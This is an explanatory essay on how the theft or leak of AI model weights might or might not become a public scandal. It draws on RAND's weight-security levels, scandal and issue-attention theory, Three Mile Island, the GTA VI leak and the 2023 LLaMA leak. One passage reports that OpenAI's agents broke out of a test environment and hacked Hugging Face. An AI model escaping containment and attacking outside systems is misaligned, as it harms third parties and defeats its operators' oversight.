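# Stolen Model Weights and AI Lab Security Failures as Public Scandals

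## Model weights and the ways a lab can lose them

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence model. Training adjusts them repeatedly, and their final values determine how the model answers a question or writes a program. Most companies that build frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, keep the weights secret. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best systems but do not release the weights. Anyone who obtained a copy and had enough computing power could run the model without the company's permission or safeguards.

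As of late 2026, no one has publicly reported a theft of a leading closed model's weights. Any judgment about how people would react to such a theft, or to another serious security failure at an AI lab, has to rest on comparable cases: earlier leaks at AI companies, espionage, pathogens that escaped from laboratories, and hacking tools that a government agency lost. Not every such lapse becomes a scandal, meaning a publicly known breach of norms that draws open condemnation and demands that someone answer for it. The copying of a file is less likely to become one because it has no visible victims on the day of the theft.

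### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, is the most detailed public study of the problem. It concentrates on the weights because the data, engineering and computing power that make a model expensive all go into producing them. It cites training cost estimates of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone who has the weights avoids repeating that work but still needs the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, and the computing power to run it. A skilled engineer may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Running the model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words) in 2024.

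"Theft" is a slightly misleading word for copying model weights, because the original stays in place and keeps working. The owner's customers notice nothing, and the owner may not either. A stolen painting leaves an empty wall, and the museum gets it back if the police find it, but the owner of copied weights cannot undo the loss. It might trace one copy and delete it, but it could never establish that no others exist.

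The owner also loses control over how people use the model. As long as the weights stay on the company's servers, customers use the model through an application programming interface, or API, which carries requests in and answers out. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted, OpenAI said its weights and source code "remain controlled" through API access. The company can screen requests, suspend an account or correct a fault for every user at once, but it can't do any of this with a stolen copy. The copy still tends to refuse dangerous requests, because that training is part of the weights, but whoever holds the weights can remove this tendency with further training.

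The files are large, though not forbiddingly so. Take a model with one trillion parameters (another word for weights), stored at 8 bits each:

- Size: 1,000,000,000,000 × 8 bits = 8 trillion bits = 1 trillion bytes, or 1 terabyte.
- Time to copy over a 1-gigabit connection: 8 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

At 16 bits per parameter, both figures double, though a portable drive can hold either version. RAND nevertheless considered size an advantage for defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to spot or block than an email attachment. If the building's only outbound connection carried one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, to send. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for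 legitimate work.

Running the copy takes servers that businesses commonly buy or rent by the hour. The weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that do the calculation. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so the trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 of them, or in practice two servers of eight. The later H200 has 141 gigabytes, so a single server of eight holds 1,128, enough for the weights and a little of the text being processed. A company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could obtain this equipment, but a hobbyist with only a laptop could not run the model. Serving millions of users would take a data centre.

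### Lapses that news reports run together

In March 2026, *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) described Anthropic's next model from leaked documents. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, security researchers had found an unsecured store of nearly 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's website, including a draft blog post, which could not be used to run the model. A reader who saw only Curry's headline could easily have concluded that the model itself had leaked.

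People use "AI security breach" to mean at least five kinds of event, which differ in what leaves the company and whether the company can get it back.

Weight theft occurs when an intruder or insider copies a model's weights without permission. The thief normally has good reason to keep it secret. A leak occurs when the weights appear in public, where anyone can download them. It can start with someone who had legitimate access, as with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

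Unauthorised use of a restricted model is less serious than theft, because the company keeps the weights and can cut the user off. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic did this in 2026 after contractors had got into Claude Mythos Preview, and that nobody took the weights. Exposed code or research secrets can be worth a great deal, but they give a competitor knowledge rather than a working model.

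In a containment failure, a company's own AI agents reach systems that it meant to keep them away from, but the weights stay in the company. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, an event that O'Brien (2026) covered in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. The hack gave an outsider a grievance from the first day. When weights are stolen, the only obvious victim is the company that failed to guard them, and people may not know whether to pity or blame it.

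Lawmakers could define the theft of a model's weights as serious even before anyone misuses the model. In a June proposal for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) listed the unauthorised removal of weights as a "Critical Safety Incident", separately from incidents that cause harm.

Distillation is related to these lapses but distinct from them. Someone asks a model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers, which copies much of the ability without a break-in. American agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on an industrial scale, in a warning that eSecurity Planet covered in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). RAND included distillation in its catalogue of ways to steal weights because its subject covered "mimicry" as well as copying. For judging public reaction, it is better to separate distillation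 from copying, because the imitator gets only an approximation of the model and the weights file never moves.

### Five levels of protection

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and identified 38 ways an attacker could obtain a model's weights. It sorted them into nine categories, which include bribery, attacks through suppliers and physical entry as well as hacking. Strong defenses against one category do not protect a lab against the others. Even if a lab's main system is very secure, an attacker can steal the weights from a second, less well guarded copy.

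The study then defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should stop. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, encryption in transit |
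| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders such as disgruntled employees | Restricted software for handling the weights, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

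In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Some of the measures would take years to put in place. The levels rest on expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. The levels are a useful common vocabulary, but a company's claim to meet SL4 does not prove that a foreign intelligence service would fail to steal its weights.

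*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026) extends the RAND framework to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. These are much harder to secure than weights, which are a definite object in a definite place. An insight may be in code, on a slide or in a researcher's head, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in casual conversation. The paper identifies 44 ways to acquire such insights and defines five matching security levels. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, so that few people know the whole of anything important. At the higher levels, this means restrictions on travel, remote work and communication that most researchers would find hard to accept.

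Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, while a stolen insight lets the thief build several generations of models, provided it has the computing power, data and engineers to do so. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cited an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that acquires a year of that progress needs much less hardware to reach the same performance. Losing an insight could be strategically worse than losing weights, and a company would also find it harder to detect or explain to the public.

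Anthropic has stated which attackers it means to withstand. Its policy for managing severe risks set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are numbered like RAND's levels but have different meanings. ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a summary of an earlier version, describes the ASL-3 security standard as protection against weight theft by non-state adversaries. The company first applied the standard to a released model with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as it announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

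That same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard to cover fewer insider threats. The earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to the company's list of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under the influence of a state. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so ASL-3 appears to fall short of it on this point.

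Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) opens with recommendations for the entire industry and moves its notes on the ASLs to an appendix. Anthropic explained the change by citing RAND's finding about SL5 and conceding that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements on its own. Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacts parts of its public safety roadmap, partly to avoid revealing its current protections to attackers, and shows the full text to its employees, its board and the trust that oversees it. The secrecy is reasonable, but after a theft the public would be learning about the state of the defences for the first time. The company could truthfully say that it had never promised to stop a foreign state, but its critics could still fault it for building the model anyway.

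### How fast a stolen model loses its value

The value of a stolen model depends on which models anyone can already download. Some developers publish their weights, and RAND remarked that there is then no value in guarding a particular copy. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, compares these open-weight models with closed ones on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single scale. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months, or 7 points.

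Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, illustrates the gap. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The error ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap, so the four-month figure is approximate.

Taken at face value, this estimate means that someone who copies a closed model on its release day has it about four months before the public can download something as good. The advantage probably lasts longer in cyber capabilities, where it matters most. An October 2026 estimate on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts that lag at six to seven months. A thief would gain more time by copying a model before its release, or by copying one that the company never released widely.

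Once open models match a stolen model, the thief loses the advantage, but the danger remains. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that nobody had to steal, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. Open models also make it harder to hold a lab responsible for a theft some months earlier, since an attacker who used AI could just as well have downloaded a model of similar strength for free.

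## Whether a lapse without victims can become a scandal

Reporters use the word "scandal" loosely, and the sociologist John Thompson tried to pin it down. Thompson (2000), in *Political Scandal*, defined it as an action or event that breaks certain norms, becomes known to other people and is serious enough for them to respond in public. He gave it five features:

- The act breaks a value, a norm or a moral code.
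- It involves some concealment, but outsiders know of it or strongly believe that it happened.
- Some of those outsiders disapprove.
- Some of them denounce it publicly.
- Disclosure may damage the reputation of whoever was responsible, though it does not always do so.

None of these features requires a victim. Charles Parnell, the leader of the Irish party in the British parliament, lost most of his power in 1890 over an affair with Mrs O'Shea, the wife of another member. A London newspaper had hinted at the affair in 1886, but his career survived. The scandal came with the divorce trial, when a cook testified that Parnell had been upstairs with Mrs O'Shea one evening when her husband arrived, and that ten minutes later Parnell rang the front doorbell. She explained that there were rope fire escapes at the window. Mr O'Shea had a grievance, but the press focused on the deceit.

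A weight theft fits the definition awkwardly because the obvious wrongdoer is the thief, and people see a break-in at a firm as a crime. The theft would become a scandal for the lab only if people believed the lab itself had broken a norm, perhaps by neglecting its defences after promising to protect the weights, or by hiding the theft. Thompson also limited scandals to wrongdoing more serious than a parking violation but less serious than a massacre. People who have never heard of model weights may see careless handling of a file as closer to the minor end of that scale.

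A separate concept, the focusing event, refers to an event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and applied it to crises and disasters, powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland considered this too broad. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out Birkland's narrower definition, in which a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. It is called "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract.

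An earthquake can be a focusing event even if nobody is to blame, and the Parnell affair was a scandal even though it revealed no problem that a new law could fix. A weight theft could qualify as a focusing event because of the harm it makes possible. It would less easily meet the requirement that policymakers and the public learn of the event at about the same time, since a lab may well tell the government long before it tells the public. Most security lapses are neither scandals nor focusing events, but only news. An outlet reports them, some people read the report, and nobody is held accountable.

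### How attention rises and falls

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, tried to explain why Americans rarely stay interested in a domestic problem for long, even when it remains unsolved. His subject was the sudden popularity of environmental causes, which had grown much faster than the environment had changed. He thought that public interest passed through five stages, nearly always in the same order, though at different speeds:

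1. Before the public notices, the problem worries only some experts and interest groups. Conditions are often worse at this point than they will be later. Racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States were his examples.
2. A dramatic event, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, alarms the public. People are also oddly cheerful at this stage, because politicians promise to solve the problem soon and many people believe them.
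3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. It would take money, and also sacrifices from those who benefit from things as they are. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, but millions of people like having one.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others are simply bored. By now another problem has usually reached the stage of alarm.
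5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the organisations that governments created to deal with it survive. The Office of Economic Opportunity, a product of the "War on Poverty", was still running programmes after poverty had left the centre of public debate.

Downs did not expect every problem to go through this cycle. Those that did tended to share three characteristics: most people did not suffer from the problem, the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and it was not exciting in itself, or had stopped being so. Weight theft meets these conditions easily. Hardly anyone suffers from it directly, many people use the products of the companies that build the models, and television crews have nothing to film when a file is copied.

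*Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of Downs's article, found the same pattern in Gallup's surveys of what Americans consider the most important problem. People always worry about the economy, while their concern about most other issues comes and goes. This is rough support at best. Downs argued from examples rather than measurements, and his stages are vague enough to fit many stories after the fact. They also don't specify how long the alarm lasts, which a forecast about a stolen model would need.

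In his last stage, a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has never discovered, and it can attract strong public interest again. Birkland held that an event can also lead to lasting changes in institutions and attitudes. DeLeo and colleagues gave the example of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. A weight theft could likewise lead to a new law even if people lost interest in it within a month.

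### The sceptical argument

These ideas give a sceptic good reason to doubt that a stolen model would hold the public's attention. The argument below is a reconstruction, and no single author has to answer for it:

1. Lasting public attention needs victims whom people can see.
2. A weight theft has no such victims when the lab discovers it.
3. Nothing else makes up for their absence, whether concealment by the lab, a hated culprit, partisan use of the story or a repetition of the lapse.

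So the story fades.

If attention always requires visible victims, nothing can substitute for them, and the last premise is redundant. A fairer reading is that the first premise describes what normally happens and the last rules out exceptions.

A theft seems to have no victims on the day it is discovered, but it may have some later. The hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, did their worst damage in 2017, after the theft. The public might not hear about a lab's loss until it has caused harm, if at all. A foreign state would be an obvious villain to substitute for victims, and in the breach of Hugging Face the lab itself was the culprit. Partisan use can also draw attention to a story, and the leading example is the dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory. These points bear on the later premises. The earlier claim that attention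 needs visible victims has its own evidence, much of it from psychology.

### The pull of a particular victim

People care more about a particular person in trouble than about a statistical one, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect. When a small child, Jessica McClure, was trapped in a well in Texas, strangers sent her family more than $700,000. The same money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive care. The economist Thomas Schelling described the effect in 1968, but it proved hard to test because naming or picturing a victim also gives people information about her, and they may be responding to that.

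Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by varying only whether the recipient had already been chosen, by chance or by a charity. In their laboratory experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each received $10 in tokens, and then half of them lost the money by drawing a card. Each student who kept the $10 could share it with one who had lost it. Some drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and the others drew it just afterwards. Neither group learned who their partners were.

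Those who had already drawn a number, and so had a settled partner, gave $3.42 on average, about 61% more than the $2.12 given by those who had not. Of those with a settled partner, 46% gave away half or more of the money, compared with 19% of the others. The share who gave nothing was similar in both groups (15% and 19%).

The researchers then tried it outside the laboratory. At the airport, shopping centres and other public places in Pittsburgh, they paid 234 people $5 each to complete a survey and handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses. The letter described four needy families. In one version the charity had already chosen which of them would get the next house, and in the other it had not. People who read that the family had been chosen gave $2.93 on average, compared with $2.33 for the others, and 69.5% of them gave something, compared with 56.9%.

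On the day of a weight theft, the possible victims are like the family that the charity has yet to choose, because someone may suffer but no one can know who. An earlier finding that Small and Loewenstein reviewed gives another reason why concern is hard to arouse. In 1997, Jenni and Loewenstein tested several explanations of the identifiable victim effect and found strong support for only one, the share of a group that is in danger. People are much more disturbed by a disease that kills 100 people out of 100 than by one that kills 100 people across a whole country. The risk from a stolen model resembles the second case because it is spread over everybody.

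Later research has cast doubt on the effect. In *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016), Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05, which means that identifiability explained about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in people's responses. The effect was stronger for a photograph of a single child in poverty. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the same literature and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. They also repeated a well-known 2007 experiment with about a thousand people and found practically no effect, though their participants made hypothetical donations and those in the original study gave real money.

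Even a large effect would have given the sceptic little support. These experiments measure how much money someone gives at a single moment, not whether people will still be following a story three weeks later or be angry with the company at the centre of it. People can pity a victim without being angry at a wrongdoer, and the reverse. The same line of research found that people also punish a wrongdoer more harshly once it is settled who he is, even if they learn nothing else about him. A theft by unknown people has neither a particular victim nor a particular culprit. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, an identified thief or a careless executive might partly make up for the lack of a victim.

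### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, and American regulators concluded that the small release of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health. But the accident dominated the news for days. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, regulators tightened the rules on operator training and emergency planning, and polls showed more opposition to new nuclear plants.

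In *Perception of Risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1987) explained this by what he called signal value, the degree to which people read an event as a warning of worse to come. A train crash can kill many people and have little effect beyond their families and friends, because the public thinks it understands trains. But a small accident in an unfamiliar system may have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign that the experts are not in control. Slovic's examples of such systems were nuclear reactors and laboratories that work with recombinant DNA, which is genetic material combined from different sources.

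On this account, a weight theft could matter a great deal to the public without hurting anyone. Frontier models are unfamiliar and poorly understood, and their own developers warn about them. If a company has described its model as dangerous and the model is then stolen, people can judge the company without understanding how the theft happened.

But Three Mile Island had advantages as a news story that a copied file would lack. Americans had associated nuclear technology with the bomb for more than thirty years, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened less than two weeks earlier. The governor advised pregnant women and small children living within five miles to leave. Well over 100,000 people left the area, and reporters could film them packing their cars. The reactor's safety also remained in doubt for several days, so every bulletin might bring something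 new.

The accident's effect on policy is also hard to isolate, since American utilities had already been cancelling reactors because of rising costs and weaker demand for electricity. The accident is still good evidence that a lapse can become a scandal without the public seeing anyone dead or injured, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without the public seeing anyone in danger. The families driving away from Harrisburg were not victims of radiation, but anyone who lived near a reactor could imagine being among them. A theft of weights would need to let people imagine themselves in danger in a similar way, and it is not obvious how it would.

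### A theft that millions watched

In August 2026 someone stole material from Grand Theft Auto VI, perhaps the most eagerly awaited video game of the decade. A persona called CyberLeek began posting footage a week before the publisher planned to show core parts of the game. The theft put no lives at risk, but *The GTA VI leaks are breaking the internet* (Kapko, 2026) called it one of the highest-profile data extortion attacks of the year and reported that every new piece of footage became a news story or a trending topic.

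The main loser was Take-Two Interactive, which owns Rockstar Games, the studio that makes the game. The previous game in the series had earned it more than $11 billion, and analysts expected sales of the new one to reach between $3.3 billion and $5.2 billion by the end of its launch week. A former FBI official told Kapko that surprise is the one crown jewel of a studio about to release a game.

This is hard to reconcile with the premise that attention needs victims, unless a company counts as a victim when its surprise is spoiled. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that a widely noticed theft must become a scandal. Investigators suspected an insider, which would normally invite questions about the studio's security, but the fallout Kapko described was directed at the leaker. Take-Two said nothing in public and went to court for subpoenas against Discord, Google, Microsoft and X to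 identify the people behind the accounts. By 24 August, judges had granted all but the one against Google. There was no sign of a public demand that the company's managers explain themselves. An article written after the first week is not enough to establish what millions of fans thought, and some may have blamed Rockstar. Still, the audience mostly seems to have wanted more footage, even though the episode had at least two of the ingredients of a scandal, a broken norm and an enormous audience.

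The leaker, CyberLeek, used the attention to make money. Besides publishing a manifesto against selling the game without discs, CyberLeek launched a cryptocurrency token, put links to it on the stolen videos and offered to sell advertising space on future leaks. The token and the advertising were worth more the more people watched. One security researcher, a fan of the series, at first thought the leak was a marketing stunt.

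A secret theft of model weights would have none of this appeal, because there would be nothing to watch. A public leak would have more of it, because people could try the model or watch others try it, but the Grand Theft Auto case suggests that some of them would be pleased to have it. Curiosity can apparently draw attention to a lapse without victims, but it doesn't lead people to condemn the lapse.

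### Hostility and competing news

If neither visible suffering nor a large audience determines which lapses become scandals, something else must. Nyhan (2015), in *Scandal Potential*, looked for an explanation in the circumstances around an allegation. He studied American presidents from 1977 to 2008 and counted a controversy about the president or the executive branch as a "media scandal" once a front-page *Washington Post* story called it a scandal in the headline or in the reporter's own words. This happened 28 times in 1,670 weeks, or about once every 60 weeks.

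The method measures the press's reaction, which can differ from the public's. The *Post* published almost 200 news reports on Whitewater, a controversy over a property investment by Bill and Hillary Clinton, before it started using the word "scandal" in 1994. Even then, according to Nyhan, the public took relatively little interest. A lapse at an AI lab could likewise become a scandal among journalists and politicians while most people ignored it.

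Nyhan argued that the press and the opposition party produce presidential scandals together. Opposition politicians make the accusations, which gives reporters sources and protection against charges of bias, and reporters give the politicians the coverage they need. He therefore expected, and found, more scandals when the opposition's voters disliked the president.

He illustrated the size of the effect with the case of Valerie Plame, a CIA officer whose name was leaked in 2003. Just 16% of Democrats approved of President Bush at the time, and the statistical model gave a 52% probability that a new scandal would start that week. If 80% of Democrats had approved of him, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the probability would have been 11%. These figures depend on an assumption about the president's underlying risk of scandal, so the size of the drop is more reliable than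 either number alone.

Nyhan also tested the idea that scandals are more likely when news is slow. He measured how crowded the news was by the average length of the first three items on the television networks' evening bulletins, which grows when a big story breaks. A large scandal lengthens those items too, so he used disasters and tragedies unrelated to the president's conduct, such as severe hurricanes, plane crashes, mass shootings and celebrity deaths, to isolate the effect of other news. None of the 28 scandals began in a week with such an event.

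| Case | Actual week | Same week with a major news event added |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to Iraq by an Italian bank's Atlanta branch, March 1992 | 10.5% probability of a new scandal | 3.6%, with an event on the scale of Princess Diana's death |
| Dismissal of federal prosecutors, March 2007 | 0.67 front-page scandal stories | Almost none, with an event on the scale of the 2006 war in Lebanon |

All the figures in the table are estimates from Nyhan's models. The study covers only a few presidents, relies mainly on one newspaper, and leaves out the strength of the evidence in each case, which he had no usable way to measure. He still considered evidence relevant. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Forecasting Political Scandals*, he said that context matters "on the margin", where it can decide whether a controversy fizzles or reaches the front page.

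Applying this to a company takes some guesswork. An AI lab has no opposition party waiting for it to fail, unless it has become closely identified with one side in politics. Politicians who dislike the industry, campaigners, rival firms or former employees might play the same role. Without them, reporters would have to sustain the accusation alone, which Nyhan thought they seldom do for long against presidents. A lab may also have more control over timing than a president. If nobody else has noticed the theft, the lab can wait for a busy news week to announce it, as far as the law allows.

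A lapse without victims could easily have been overlooked in November 2026, when several government breaches were in the news at once. According to Hackaday (2026), a technology news site that drew on reports from several other outlets, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of an unclassified intelligence system. People familiar with the investigation said that early signs pointed to China. The FBI was investigating a hack of the National Crime Information Center, intruders had got into the system that the Agriculture Department uses to pay farmers, and a Treasury unit that fights financial crime had taken some of its systems offline. Colorado reported that an attack on its digital identity app had probably exposed the data of nearly 150,000 people. Hackaday's round-up gave these victims only part of a sentence, which also reported that the app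 was still down.

This competition is looser than the kind Nyhan measured, which came from single stories large enough to take over the evening news. Half a dozen moderate breaches might produce many short items and still count as a slow news week on his scale. But they would compete for the same few reporters who cover computer security, and for the patience of readers who have already seen several such headlines that month.

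Repetition may affect officials differently. DeLeo and colleagues cited research showing that a single event seldom creates an opportunity to change policy, and that such opportunities arise more often as experience of a problem accumulates. A theft of model weights during a run of government breaches could therefore get less coverage than it would have alone, but lawmakers could be readier to act on it.

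## The LLaMA leak of 2023

The leak of LLaMA, a language model from Facebook's owner Meta, is the best real test so far of how people react when a leading company's weights reach the public. The test is imperfect because Meta was already giving the weights to outsiders. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta's announcement of 24 February, invited researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry to apply for access, which Meta decided case by case. Meta licensed the model only for non-commercial research, to prevent misuse.

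The model came in four versions, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, which were unusually good for their size. Meta's accompanying paper, *LLaMA* (2023), reported that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model more than ten times as large, on most tests.

### From the application form to 4chan

A week later, a user called llamanon posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent lets people download a large file from one another, so there is no central server for the owner to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates the post to Friday 3 March. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* puts it on Thursday evening, Indian time. Someone then joked about the application form by proposing to add the torrent to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share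 code, to "save bandwidth".

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, made the files much easier to get. In an interview transcript he posted under his username, shawwn (2023), he explained that the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the part he already had. It contained the download link Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked, and the weights downloaded from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes per second. At 16 bits per parameter, the four models total about 236 gigabytes, which would take 18 minutes to download at that speed.

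Presser shared the link publicly, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He had his own copy online 90 minutes later, using a hosting service that doesn't charge for downloads. By 6 March his announcement had more than 140,000 views.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice, in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. It continued to share the model with researchers and asked websites to remove copies on copyright grounds. The largest known removal followed Meta's notice to GitHub (2023) of 20 March, which named Presser's download tool. GitHub took down the whole network of 403 repositories derived from the tool, but people who already had the weights kept them.

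The leaker had left a personal identifier in the files, according to Analytics India Magazine, and Presser thought Meta could easily match the link to the person who had received it. Meta does not seem to have publicly named anyone.

### Developers, critics and the press

Many programmers were delighted by the leak. The smallest model needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory at first, but users soon got it running on a single consumer graphics card. *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the 13-billion-parameter version ran on a MacBook.

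The early results were often poor. A question about the meaning of life produced advice to be happy and then the line "I'm not really a party girl." Meta had trained the model only to continue text, without the further training, called fine-tuning, that makes a model answer questions like a chatbot. Other people soon fine-tuned it. A chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog gives the original 13-billion-parameter model a quality score of 68%, with ChatGPT at 100%. Alpaca, a version from Stanford University, scored 76% two weeks later, and another version, Vicuna, reached 92% a week after that. These scores are rough because OpenAI's GPT-4 did the grading.

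In a leaked memo, which SemiAnalysis published as *Google "We Have No Moat"*, a Google researcher described a "tremendous outpouring of innovation" after LLaMA leaked. The leak was not the only cause, since Stanford had obtained the model from Meta legitimately.

People who worked on AI risk were more critical. Jeffrey Ladish, a security researcher, predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" in a tweet that The Verge quoted in *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. He blamed Meta for releasing the weights at all. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the spread of such models a kind of "race to the bottom". Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta was now in the worst position, because the model was still fairly closed to the public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it.

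Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, worried instead that companies would stop trusting academics with their models. That would have harmed identifiable people, but Meta did not retaliate.

The technology press covered the leak as part of the debate over open and closed AI. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023), a newsletter for the business magazine *Fortune*, did the same, though it opened with a fake recording of Taylor Swift and turned to LLaMA several paragraphs later. Guzman was writing on 8 March. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed two days later, and OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, so technology reporters had much else to cover.

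There is little evidence that the wider public noticed the leak. Presser's 140,000 views came largely from people who already followed AI. Meta's *Llama 2* announcement reported more than 100,000 requests for access by July, presumably also from people who followed AI. The Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38% the previous December. But Pew asked about AI in general, and ChatGPT is a far likelier reason for the change than a leak most people had probably never heard of. A poll that asked about the leak by name would be better evidence.

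### The senators' letter

The strongest official reaction came three months after the leak. On 6 June 2023, U.S. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to demand an explanation. The two led the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law.

The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks and criticized Meta rather than the leaker. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread and appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment before the release. They also complained that LLaMA had few safeguards. It wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. The senators conceded in the same letter that open models had real benefits for research, safety and competition.

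They asked nine questions, the first of them in five parts, and wanted answers by 15 June. They wanted to know:

- how many researchers Meta had approved, and how it had vetted them
- what it had done to keep the weights from spreading
- what it had done since the leak to trace misuse and limit the damage
- whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead
- whether it had any rule for deciding that a model was too capable to release.

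The last two questions were about whether Meta trained its AI on the personal data of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp users, an older grievance that had little to do with the leak.

The two senators were accusing the company itself of breaking a norm, which is the kind of accusation a scandal needs. Few people who used the model sided with them. The experts VentureBeat interviewed, most of them friendly to open-source software, attacked the senators instead. One called the letter a "nasty gram" meant to intimidate. Another said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had testified to the same subcommittee three weeks earlier and agreed with calls for a new AI regulator.

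The hearing probably explains the letter better than any new fact about LLaMA. Congress had taken up AI, and the leak was a ready example. This fits Nyhan's argument that accusations depend on politicians who find them useful, though here the two parties agreed.

Not much followed. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat and told his staff that Meta remained committed to open research. Meta does not appear to have published a reply to the nine questions. A week after the letter, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* relayed a report that Meta was preparing a version for business use. In September the two senators proposed a licensing system for developers of advanced models, but Congress did not enact it. The proposal came after a series of hearings on AI and is hard to attribute to the leak.

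### The harm people expected and the harm they found

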